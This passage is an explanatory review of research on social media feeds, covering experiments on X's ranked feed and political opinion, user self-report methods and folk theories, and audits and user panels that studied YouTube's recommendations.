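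Neither switch affected people's party allegiance or their hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation). Switching the ranked feed on changed a combined measure of the two by an estimated −0.004 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The ranked feed does seem to have changed people's opinions on particular issues.

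### Why switching off did not undo the shift

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were also 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

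People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the study, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds, whichever feed they were using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for people assigned to switch to the ranked feed than for people assigned not to switch, a difference that did not exist before the experiment.

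Someone who turns off the ranking may therefore keep seeing the activists it introduced. This could also explain why Meta's experiments found no effect on attitudes. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, presents the lasting follows as the explanation for the asymmetry. The paper claims only that they help to explain it.

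Caution is justified because the researchers did not switch the ranked feed on and then off again for anyone. They inferred that new opinions persist by comparing different people, and never observed one surviving a return to the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond more strongly to a ranked one for reasons that no survey captured. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that personality could still play a part. The evidence on which accounts people followed comes from a smaller group, because only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed shared their account names.

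The switching-off experiment had enough data to detect a full reversal, but none appeared. It included three-quarters of the participants, so it was the more precise of the two experiments. Switching off moved the combined index by 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. A full reversal would have moved it by 0.12 in the liberal direction.

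### Who took part, and what experts objected

The sample was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. Two-thirds used X every day, and 58% had completed at least four years of university. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and barely among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test that difference reliably. The average effect might therefore be larger in a group with more Republicans.

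Four academics assessed the work for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). They praised the randomised design, and most of their objections concerned how far the results generalise. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra pointed out that a seven-week experiment cannot show the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that X keeps changing its algorithm, and that a study of regular users doesn't show how the feed would affect new users.

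The whole shift comes from established users who had opted out of the default feed. They are the closest available substitute for people seeing a ranked feed for the first time, but they had all used X before, and at most about a quarter of users resemble them.

Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome objected to reading the result as evidence of an ideological design. The algorithm promotes posts that attract reactions, and in the United States in 2023 those happened to be more conservative. The same ranking could push users in a different political direction in a country where other views attract the most reactions. The experiment can't resolve this question, since random assignment shows how the feed affected people but not why X's software ranked posts as it did.

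### Reordering the feed with an extension

Switching feeds changes many posts at once, so neither Meta's experiments nor the one on X could isolate the kind of post that matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind. Without X's involvement, their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed as it loaded, sent the posts to a server and displayed them in a new order. This took about three seconds, so the researchers imposed the same delay on the control groups.

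A language model on the server checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. They used an unaltered feed for three days, and then the researchers intervened for a week. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the page for a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra flagged posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. The researchers took the extra posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock of posts.

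Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused them.

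The sizes of these effects are harder to explain. Removing 91% of flagged posts changed people's feelings by about as much as adding 23%. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference, and hostile posts from a person's own side may affect them more than a typical flagged post does.

Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness of about four or five points out of 100, but neither change was detectable in the survey taken the day after the study ended. Because that survey came so soon, the experiment can't show how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

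About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have guessed what the researchers were testing and adjusted their answers to match. Gauthier and colleagues could not hide the treatment because their participants had to know which feed to use.

Meta's experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced one whole feed with another, while Piccardi and colleagues' extension experiment on X targeted the tenth of the feed most likely to provoke hostility. That could explain why the results differed, though Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* presents them as contradictory. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on hostility when people switched whole feeds on X, so the results could differ even without a difference between platforms. The extension experiment shows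 that a feed can make people like the other party less, but not how much of Americans' hostility X's own ranking has caused.

### Do feeds amplify what people value?

An experiment can show that a feed changed people without showing whether it gave them what they wanted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports on the 806 Twitter users whose feeds Efstratiou and colleagues later analysed. It notes that almost no earlier studies had compared how well ranked feeds and simple alternatives give users what they want.

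For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The participants completed a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and installed an extension that recorded their ranked and chronological feeds. An AI model identified the values that each post expressed.

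Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes a study that compared two feeds belonging to the same person, without randomising anything. It checked whether the person held the values that were more common in the ranked feed. The accounts people followed generally reflected their values, but the correlation between a person's values and those that the ranking amplified was negative. The ranked feed gave more space to posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and less to posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

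The mismatch affected supporters of both parties but was larger for Democrats. In an article republished by the technology site Stuff, members of the research team said it was more than four times as large. That ratio is little guide to the size of the mismatch, since a mismatch four times as large as a very small one is still small.

Epstein and colleagues think replies are responsible. For 24 hours after recording the feeds, they tracked what participants liked, reposted and replied to. Participants generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats, on average, replied to posts slightly at odds with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but X weighted them heavily in its ranking. Someone who argued with a post would therefore tend to see more posts like it.

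Most engagement went to posts that people agreed with, so the results don't support the broad claim in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users engage more with content they disagree with. Stanford HAI, a university institute, helped to fund the research.

The comparison doesn't show that replies caused the mismatch. The researchers observed the replies after they had recorded the feeds, so they could only use them as a proxy for earlier replies. The gap between the parties also has a simpler explanation. Petrova reports that posts popular across the platform tended to match Republican values. A ranking that merely favoured popular posts would then look misaligned to Democrats, even if it didn't use their replies at all. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational and that a larger supply of right-wing content on X might account for the difference.

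X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, posted a reply on 18 August 2026 (date from Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). Bier confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". The software's reply predictions had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to attract reactions), and the company had known that angry replies brought people more of it. In July, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends. Bier credited this change with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude.

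Bier's account makes the reply mechanism more believable for 2024 because Bier had seen the system from the inside. The claimed improvement is weaker evidence because Bier offered no data that outsiders could check.

### Where real users and test accounts agree

The results of the experiment with real users and the audit by Morosini and colleagues largely agree on what X's ranked feed contains. The table shows how much more common each type of post was in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

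| Type of post | Real users, summer 2023 | Test accounts, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +8% | +14% |
| Conservative or right-leaning | +20% | +23% |
| Liberal or left-leaning | +3% | −6% (not significant) |

The close agreement on conservative posts is partly luck, since the two teams labelled posts with different software and worked more than a year apart. The shared direction is more informative, because a similar tilt among real users makes it less likely that quirks of the language model created the one in the audit. Both studies also found the tilt on both sides of politics. Among the Democrats in the experiment, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked one.

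The experiment was worth running because it measured outcomes that test accounts cannot have, such as a change in opinion of Zelensky. Researchers could question the language model that operates a test account, but they would learn about the model rather than the public.

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranked feed had its lasting effect by leading users to follow activists, whom they then kept following. Test accounts can follow people too, but those in the 2024 audit followed almost nobody new, so the feed had little chance to affect them in this way. Auditors could program accounts to follow activists more readily, but they would first need data on real users' behaviour to know which activists to follow and how readily.

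Auditors are better placed to test whether replying to hostile posts brings more of them. They could give several accounts the same history, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok, then have some reply to posts that others only read. The 6.8% figure from real users would suggest a realistic reply rate. But replies on X are public, so the test accounts would have to start arguments with real people.

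## What can users tell researchers about their own feeds?

Gauthier and colleagues asked people about their opinions and learned that X's ranked feed had shifted them. A log can show that someone watched a video to the end, but not whether they enjoyed it, why they opened the app, or how they think the video reached them. Only the user can answer those questions, and the answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

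### Ways of asking

*Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviews 169 publications on how people understand the algorithms in the media they use. Interviews were the main method in 42 of them, surveys in 25, and surveys containing an experiment in another ten. Diaries, focus groups and a few other methods together accounted for only eight.

Researchers can use surveys to ask many people the same questions, such as how well YouTube's buttons work or which values they hold. They can also show participants something and record their reactions, as Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2021) did with 292 American Facebook users in late 2019 for *Making sense of algorithmic profiling*. The researchers first asked participants how they thought Facebook chose their advertisements. They then directed participants to two pages, at least seven steps from the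 home screen, listing the interests and categories Facebook had assigned to them. Only 21% had ever visited the first page and 13% the second. Nearly half (47.6%) judged their categories accurate, while 27.7% judged them inaccurate. One white woman reported that Facebook had categorised her as a Black man. Another participant, who had no children and hated cats, found motherhood and cats on the list.

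These people knew whether the platform's guesses about them were true, which an auditor usually can't find out. But they could judge only what Facebook chose to display. Many were underwhelmed and decided that Facebook knew less than they had feared. Büchi and colleagues call this algorithmic disillusionment, and warn that the pages almost certainly show only what Facebook considers presentable. A silly list of interests is therefore weak evidence that the company knows little.

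Interviews let researchers follow up on an answer, but people find it hard to describe personalisation they no longer notice. To address this, Hossein Derakhshan, a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics, has people use a Spotify account that somebody else has trained, and interviews them during and after the swap. They can't find their usual playlists, and they start to imagine the account's owner. When they get their own accounts back a few weeks later, they notice things they had forgotten or no longer like. The idea comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who in the 1960s broke small social rules, such as by haggling over fixed prices in a supermarket, to expose what people take for granted.

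In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they use a service. In a diary study, they record events as they happen, which relies less on memory. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) used both with 23 people in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*. Each person spent about an hour on a video call, searching Google Images for results that might harm someone and explaining what they noticed. Over the next 14 days, the group sent in 160 reports of similar things they came across online. The researchers paid $5 per report, up to $30 per person, which covers at most 138 reports. At least 22 reports therefore earned nothing, so money can't have been the only motive, though it may well have encouraged people to report doubtful cases.

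In a vignette study, participants respond to short stories about invented people. In *Making Sense of Algorithm*, Felaco (2025) presented five vignettes to 50 Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26. In one, Chiara has just joined TikTok, sees videos that don't interest her and doesn't know how to get different ones. In another, Andrea makes good videos on LGBTQ+ subjects that follow TikTok's rules, yet few people see them. Participants said whether they had experienced anything similar and what the character should do. Felaco left the word "algorithm" out of the stories to avoid suggesting an answer. Because everyone responds to the same situations, their answers are easier to compare than accounts of 50 different feeds. People may also be franker about a character than about themselves.

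Most participants understood that TikTok tailors its feed automatically. Far fewer suspected that software was responsible for Andrea's small audience, and the usual advice was to make better or funnier videos. Felaco attributes this difference to users seeing the effects of recommendation every day but rarely noticing moderation (removing or hiding content) unless it happens to them. However, the story doesn't give the actual cause, so no answer could be right or wrong, and the study measured beliefs about moderation rather than knowledge of it.

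What participants advise a character to do can also differ from what they do themselves. One participant knew that interacting more with TikTok would improve the feed, but waited for better videos to turn up, "maybe out of laziness". Felaco also recruited through a post on a research assistant's TikTok account, so TikTok's recommender system probably influenced who took part.

### What a preference for chronological feeds means

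In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds* (2026), 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, more preferred algorithmic feeds (44%) than chronological ones (38%).

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news article about the poll, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. That is possible, but people who already like algorithmic feeds may simply use social media more. Age could also explain the pattern. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. Suppose 60% of heavy users and 10% of light users are under 30, and preferences depend only on age group. Then 37% of heavy users and about 20% of light users would prefer an algorithmic feed, even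 if using social media never changed anyone's mind.

People who prefer one kind of feed may still like the other. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, a set of tables from another survey, reports separate ratings for each kind. About 76% of people rated a chronological feed as very or somewhat good, and 48% said the same of an algorithmic one. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have rated both as good.

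People also don't always use what they say they prefer. About three-quarters of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues started on X's ranked feed, the default. They were regular users of one platform, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with a poll of the public, but a default can keep people on a feed they wouldn't choose in a survey. The 2026 poll is decent evidence that many Americans would like the option of a chronological feed, but it can't show how many would use it or whether they would be happier if they did.

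### How far to trust self-reports

Users can more easily say whether they like their feed than describe what it contains, because they are unlikely to count the posts they scroll past. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, reports that social media shows people twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. It adds that only 13% of voters for the right-wing party Reform UK see content from someone they know, compared with 23% of Green voters. The two groups may have different feeds, use different apps, or differ in which posts they notice and remember, and a survey alone can't separate these explanations.

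When researchers have compared users' answers with records, the two have often matched only loosely. In Park's news app, people's stated interests only partly matched their clicks, and Kmetty and Stefkovics found that willingness to donate data poorly predicted whether people donated it.

People may also give answers that make them look better. *Empire Amplifier*, a YouTube audit run from Kyrgyzstan, drew on earlier interviews with parents in Bishkek, the capital. The parents said their children spent at least two to three hours a day with online media. The researchers think the real figure is probably much higher, because the stigma around screen time leads parents to understate it. But the parents correctly believed that their children watched mostly Russian-language videos. Of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watching, 70 were in Russian.

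Under-reporting is most misleading when some groups do it more than others. Suppose children in two towns all watch four hours a day. If all parents report half the true figure, a survey will get the total wrong but correctly find no difference between the towns. If parents in one town feel no stigma and report four hours, while parents in the other report two, the survey will find a difference that doesn't exist.

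### Folk theories and what they predict

A user's answer can be useful to researchers even when it is wrong, if people act on it. A folk theory is a user's own explanation of how an algorithm works. For example, Ines, the nurse with the video app, has a folk theory when she decides that she is seeing political videos because her brother borrowed her phone. Büchi and colleagues recount that Eslami and colleagues used the concept in 2016 to study how people thought Facebook put together its news feed. A year later, DeVito and colleagues defined folk theories as the informal, intuitive explanations that people develop for what a technology does.

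Some folk theories are quite accurate. One of Felaco's participants had noticed that watching football videos and scrolling quickly past other sports brought up more football. Other theories are doubtful. Another participant and one of the Facebook users believed that phones listen to conversations through the microphone. The Facebook user had seen an advertisement for something just discussed with a spouse. Büchi and colleagues think such advertising more probably comes from combining Facebook's data with other sources.

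Folk theories predict behaviour, and the behaviour then changes the feed. Felaco credits Rader and Gray with describing this loop between what users do and what they experience. In the notation of Morosini and colleagues, a theory is part of the user's habits, $\pi$, so it influences every action that feeds the loop. If Ines thinks the political videos are her brother's fault and will soon stop, she may let them play, and the app may count that as interest. If she thinks the app has misjudged her, she may press "Not interested", and the feed would then develop differently.

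Acting on a theory can also backfire. One family in Bishkek blocked popular Russian video bloggers, hoping YouTube would suggest more videos in Kyrgyz. The recommendations did change, as the parents expected, but the children then watched almost exclusively in English.

Algorithm literacy is the knowledge and skill people need to deal with algorithms. Most researchers who study it don't check whether users are right. Of the 169 publications that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, 102 examined people's own views of algorithms, and only 15 compared their knowledge with a factual benchmark. One reason is that outsiders don't know the correct answers either, since companies keep the software secret and often change it. Those 15 mostly tested knowledge of undisputed facts, such as whether Facebook personalises its news feed. Gagrčin and colleagues also point out that most studies describe how people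 cope with algorithms but don't assess whether their tactics work.

Audits can supply some of the missing answers. One of Felaco's participants advised Chiara to use the "Not interested" button, and tests by Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this is good advice on TikTok if the user presses it persistently. Researchers could use the same cloning method to test other theories collected in interviews. They would copy one account several times, have each copy act on a different theory, and compare the feeds.

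### Should research start from use?

Derakhshan would go further and have researchers study what platforms do in people's lives, instead of treating the algorithm as the main object of study. A feed has no fixed content, and nobody can experience the same one twice, whereas viewers who may interpret a film differently have still all seen the same film. Lotz (2026), in *How we use social media and YouTube*, mentions living with three other social media users and being regularly astonished by how little their online worlds overlap. Derakhshan adds that algorithms are bound up with one another, with the rest of the app and with users' data, so people can't experience one separately. Users can describe life with a toaster but not with the electricity that powers it, and they notice an algorithm about as little as they notice electricity.

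Audit results can go out of date as feeds change, and Mosnar and colleagues had great trouble repeating even a recent audit. This doesn't make audits invalid, because auditors don't need to see the same feed twice. They can run many matched accounts and compare averages, much as a pollster can study public opinion without finding two identical voters.

A more serious problem with starting only from use is that some harms are invisible to the people they affect. Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 30% of men and 20% of women. A woman who doesn't see it has nothing to report, and neither does a woman who does. Comparing notes with friends won't help much either. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

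$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.3-0.2)^2}\approx 290$$

people in each group. However perceptive the participants are, 20 interviews can't reveal a gap of this kind. In the TikTok audit by Solarova and colleagues, the adults' accounts received far more formal advertisements than the minors' accounts, a contrast that neither a teenager nor an adult could have seen in their own feed.

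In rare cases, two people are well placed to compare how a system treats them. The technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson found that his Apple Card had 20 times the credit limit of his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. This was a good reason to suspect that the system was biased against women, but one couple's experience can't show how it treats women in general.

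### When users find the problem first

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) include the Apple Card among the 15 cases they collected in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. Everyday algorithm auditing is their term for people noticing harmful behaviour by an algorithm in daily use and investigating it, with or without technical training.

A well-known case of users testing an algorithm began in 2020, when a researcher named Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call with a Black colleague, whose face Zoom's software had failed to recognise. Twitter automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland, who is white. After he pointed this out, other users posted test images, and many found that Twitter's cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. They built on each other's results and argued over counter-examples. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before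 using it, but people were using it in ways the company had not anticipated.

The cropping software was unusually easy for users to investigate because it chose the crop by predicting which part of an image people would look at, so anyone could repeat someone else's test with the same picture. Users of a personalised feed can't do this, because a different result may only reflect a different history. Shen and colleagues also include a group of users who found that TikTok was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. A creator whose audience shrinks can suspect suppression, but will find it much harder to rule out a change in viewers' tastes. Even for the cropping software, a public thread doesn't reliably show how often the bias occurs, since striking examples spread further than dull ones. Measuring its frequency takes a systematic test, and several of the 15 cases, including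 Sweeney's search for her own name, led to one.

Professional auditors miss some harms because they don't know where to look. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after the software's release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Someone who attends a mosque would probably have noticed the error at once.

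The study by DeVos and colleagues supports this explanation. What their 23 participants searched for, and how they interpreted the results, depended heavily on their own experience of bias. This dependence also creates blind spots. The researchers invited every man who filled in the recruitment form but still ended up with half as many men as women, and no volunteer described themselves as very conservative. A group like this could easily overlook harms that mainly affect people who did not take part. It helped somewhat that participants discussed some of the reported cases in workshops after the diary study, and DeVos and colleagues found this shared interpretation invaluable.

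### A YouTube audit that began with families

*Empire Amplifier* shows how users' knowledge can shape an audit from the start. Members of the research team had spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, with 46 children in total. Many of the children answered in Russian when adults spoke to them in Kyrgyz, and parents blamed YouTube. The parents wanted to know whether YouTube was steering their children towards Russian and, if so, what they could do about it.

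The researchers had seen children find videos on YouTube's homepage, by searching, and by tapping suggestions, and designed an experiment for each. All three experiments used automated browsers without Google accounts. Students in Bishkek then identified the languages in 10,741 different videos by hand, because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

The researchers recorded the first six YouTube homepage recommendations in each of 232 new browsers in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek, while Kochkor had slightly more Russian videos, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers found no significant difference between the two places, so YouTube apparently did not adjust its recommendations to the village's language.

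For searches, the researchers used Google Trends, a public record of what people search for, to find 59 terms popular with children and 85 popular with adults. They confirmed 35 of the children's terms from their observations of the families and the histories on the families' devices. Because the children's terms were more often in Russian, the researchers translated every term into both Kyrgyz and Russian and compared equal numbers of searches. The odds that a result was in Kyrgyz were only 0.12 times as high for children's topics as for adults' topics. If half of the results for adults' topics were in Kyrgyz, about 11% of those for children's topics would be. Terms spelled the same in both languages, such as the video game title Minecraft, mostly brought up Russian videos.

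In the browsing experiment, each browser watched ten videos to build a history and then took eight random steps through YouTube's recommendations.

| Videos watched first | Recommendations over the next eight steps |
|---|---|
| Russian, for children | Mostly Russian throughout |
| Kyrgyz, for adults | Mostly Kyrgyz throughout |
| Kyrgyz, for children | Kyrgyz the most common at first, but behind English and wordless videos by the end |

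YouTube can therefore keep recommending Kyrgyz videos to someone who watches them, but it didn't do so for the simulated children. The simulated children's results support the parents' fear that their language was losing out. They give less support to *Empire Amplifier*'s claim that children who show a strong preference for Kyrgyz will still see more Russian when they browse, because the videos reported as overtaking Kyrgyz ones were in English or had no words.

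The cause is uncertain. A shortage of Kyrgyz videos doesn't explain it on its own, because two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours for children. But Russian and English videos may still be far more numerous or more popular, and the researchers accept that either could contribute. The audit also can't show that YouTube changed the language children speak. The researchers heard children quoting Russian videos, but those children were also growing up in a city where many people, sometimes including their parents, speak Russian.

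To answer the parents' second question, the researchers simulated a family sharing one device. They had a browser play ten videos for adults, pause for five minutes and then play ten for children. When the adult's videos were in Kyrgyz, YouTube recommended more Kyrgyz videos than it did on a child's own device, even if the child's videos were in Russian. For children who already watched in Kyrgyz, some of the benefit may have come from the longer viewing history rather than from the adult's videos. The researchers still recommend sharing devices, along with translating children's searches into Kyrgyz and making playlists. They have not reported whether this works for real families, whose children may ignore the Kyrgyz videos that YouTube suggests.

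The team also tried the audit in Algeria, where they expected YouTube to favour French, the former colonial language, but it most often recommended recitations from the Quran. Without knowing how Algerians used YouTube or what worried them about it, the researchers could not say what the result meant.

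## Why did audits and user panels disagree about extreme videos on YouTube?

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics feared a "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last, so that someone who starts with ordinary politics ends up watching white nationalists. YouTube changed its recommender system in 2019. It later announced that viewing of "borderline" and misleading videos from its recommendations had fallen by half, according to *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022).

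Researchers who looked for rabbit holes after that change reached different conclusions. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's (2022) *Systematic review* of earlier work concluded that YouTube's recommendations can help lead people to problematic videos, and a very large audit with test accounts seemed to agree. But studies of real viewers suggested that people mostly reached such videos in other ways. The main data in this dispute run from mid-2020 to early 2023, so they can't show what YouTube did before 2019 or what it does today.

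### Accounts that always play the next video

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran about 100,000 test accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The audit took place in 2021 and 2022, according to UC Davis, the team's university. Each account had one of five political slants, from very left to very right, and built a watch history by playing 100 random videos with that slant for 30 seconds each. The accounts were browsers that YouTube recognised by their cookies, because the team could not create 100,000 Google logins.

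To score a video's slant, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts ($L$) and right-wing accounts ($R$) those people followed, and calculated

$$\text{slant}=\frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

A video would score $32/40$, or 0.8, if the people who shared it followed 36 of the right-wing accounts and four of the left-wing ones. Videos scoring 0.6 or higher counted as very right, and those scoring below −0.6 as very left.

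Haroon and colleagues describe trained accounts as a middle ground between accounts with no history and real viewers. Some earlier auditors used accounts with no history, as Figeac and colleagues did for French news, but such accounts can't show how YouTube treats someone whose tastes it has learned. Real viewers have histories, but what they watch depends on their own choices as well as YouTube's recommendations. A trained account has a history that triggers personalisation, and after training no user's choices affect what it receives, so the researchers can attribute whatever it receives to YouTube.

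This is a good argument about recommendations, but it doesn't extend to viewing. Training gives an account a history somewhat like a person's, but the account then plays whatever comes next, which few people do.

On the homepage, YouTube gave the accounts more of what they had watched. The first video was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Among the first eight videos, those shares fell to 48.0% and 33.6%. This is personalisation, but a rabbit hole also requires the recommendations to get more extreme as the viewer keeps watching.

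To test whether recommendations became more extreme, each account started from a random video in the training set and played 20 successive recommendations. Among videos on the account's side, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. Haroon and colleagues call these shifts too small to matter much for democracy.

They also counted recommendations from a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as politically problematic. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and then declined. About 36% of the accounts came across at least one, which is roughly compatible with those low percentages. If 2% of recommendations at every step came from such channels, the chance of meeting at least one in 20 steps would be $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33%. The list is also broad, including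 QAnon and white-identity channels as well as channels labelled only "Socialist" or "ReligiousConservative".

Haroon and colleagues report that very-right accounts received 37% more very-right videos by the end of the trail. This figure compares the twentieth recommendation with the starting video, which the researchers had picked at random. The share of very-right videos was already 1.7 times the starting level at the first recommendation, and it had dropped to about 1.4 times by the twentieth. YouTube returned these accounts to very-right videos immediately, but the later recommendations do not show a progression toward more extreme content.

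The published audit also makes milder claims than its first version. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) wrote in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* that YouTube directs users, especially right-leaning ones, to "increasingly radical content". The journal version reports no meaningful increase in extremity, which removes some of the audit's disagreement with the studies of real viewers.

Audits also disagree with each other. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube's algorithm favours the right, whereas a 2023 audit with 360 bots, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, concluded the opposite. Each of those bots had its own Google account, which may partly explain the disagreement.

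### What 1,181 people watched

Chen and colleagues recorded real people's use of YouTube between July and December 2020. YouGov surveyed 4,000 Americans, and 1,181 of them installed a browser extension, which ran for a median of 133 days. Unlike a tracking panel's log, the extension saved the YouTube pages themselves, so the researchers could see which videos YouTube had recommended and, from the "Subscribe" button, whether the viewer already followed the channel.

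The researchers used experts' lists to define two kinds of channel. The 322 "alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's, the most prominent, accounted for over a fifth of the time participants spent on these channels. The 290 "extremist" channels include those of white supremacists such as David Duke.

About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video, and 6% watched at least one extremist video. A few people in each group did most of the watching. After weighting, 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about seven people in a sample of this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

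In a 2018 survey, these viewers tended to express resentment towards women and Black people. The researchers' statistical model predicts that someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes. Since the survey came first, watching these channels in 2020 can't have caused the answers, though watching them before the survey could have.

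Most views came from people who already subscribed to channels of this kind. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85%. Links from outside YouTube preceded 52% of views of alternative videos and 47% of views of extremist ones, but they also preceded 41% to 42% of views of other videos, so they are less distinctive than the paper's title implies. The sites those links came from differed more. Sites with small audiences and loose moderation, such as Gab and 4chan, came just before 9.3% of views of extremist videos.

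Chen and colleagues then gave "rabbit hole" a strict definition, with four conditions that they applied one after another.

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video's channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
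| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions make sense for counting people to whom YouTube showed something new and unexpected, but they also exclude anyone who subscribed because of a recommendation the month before. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, and 3% of American adults is close to eight million people.

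The sample probably lowers the count further. YouGov surveyed 1,000 people chosen because they had given highly resentful answers in 2018, and only 97 of them installed the extension, compared with 778 of 2,000 in the nationally representative group. Weighting can correct for this only if the 97 watch the same things as the 903 who stayed out. That may not be true, because some of the 903 may have stayed out to keep university researchers from seeing what they watch.

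### Two percentages of different things

The audit's 2.5% and the panel's 0.01% look like rival estimates of one quantity, but they have different denominators.

| | Haroon and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data from | 2021 and 2022 | July to December 2020 |
| Who picked the videos | The researchers at first, then YouTube | The participants |
| Measure of extremity | Slant of each video, and a list of 4,150 channels | Lists of 322 alternative and 290 extremist channels |
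| Headline figure | 2.5% of recommendations at the tenth step came from problematic channels | 0.01% of video visits met all four conditions |
| What it describes | What YouTube offers a viewer who accepts everything | How often people accept an unfamiliar and more extreme offer |

Audits and user panels can both be right about the same platform if the audits count the videos that YouTube recommends and the panels count the recommendations that viewers follow. Suppose 2% of recommended videos are extreme, and a typical viewer is a tenth as likely to pick one of these as to pick any other video. An audit would then find that 2% of recommendations were extreme, while a panel would find that about 0.2% of the recommendations viewers followed were.

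Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click. They say their audit shows the effects that would emerge if users followed the recommendations.

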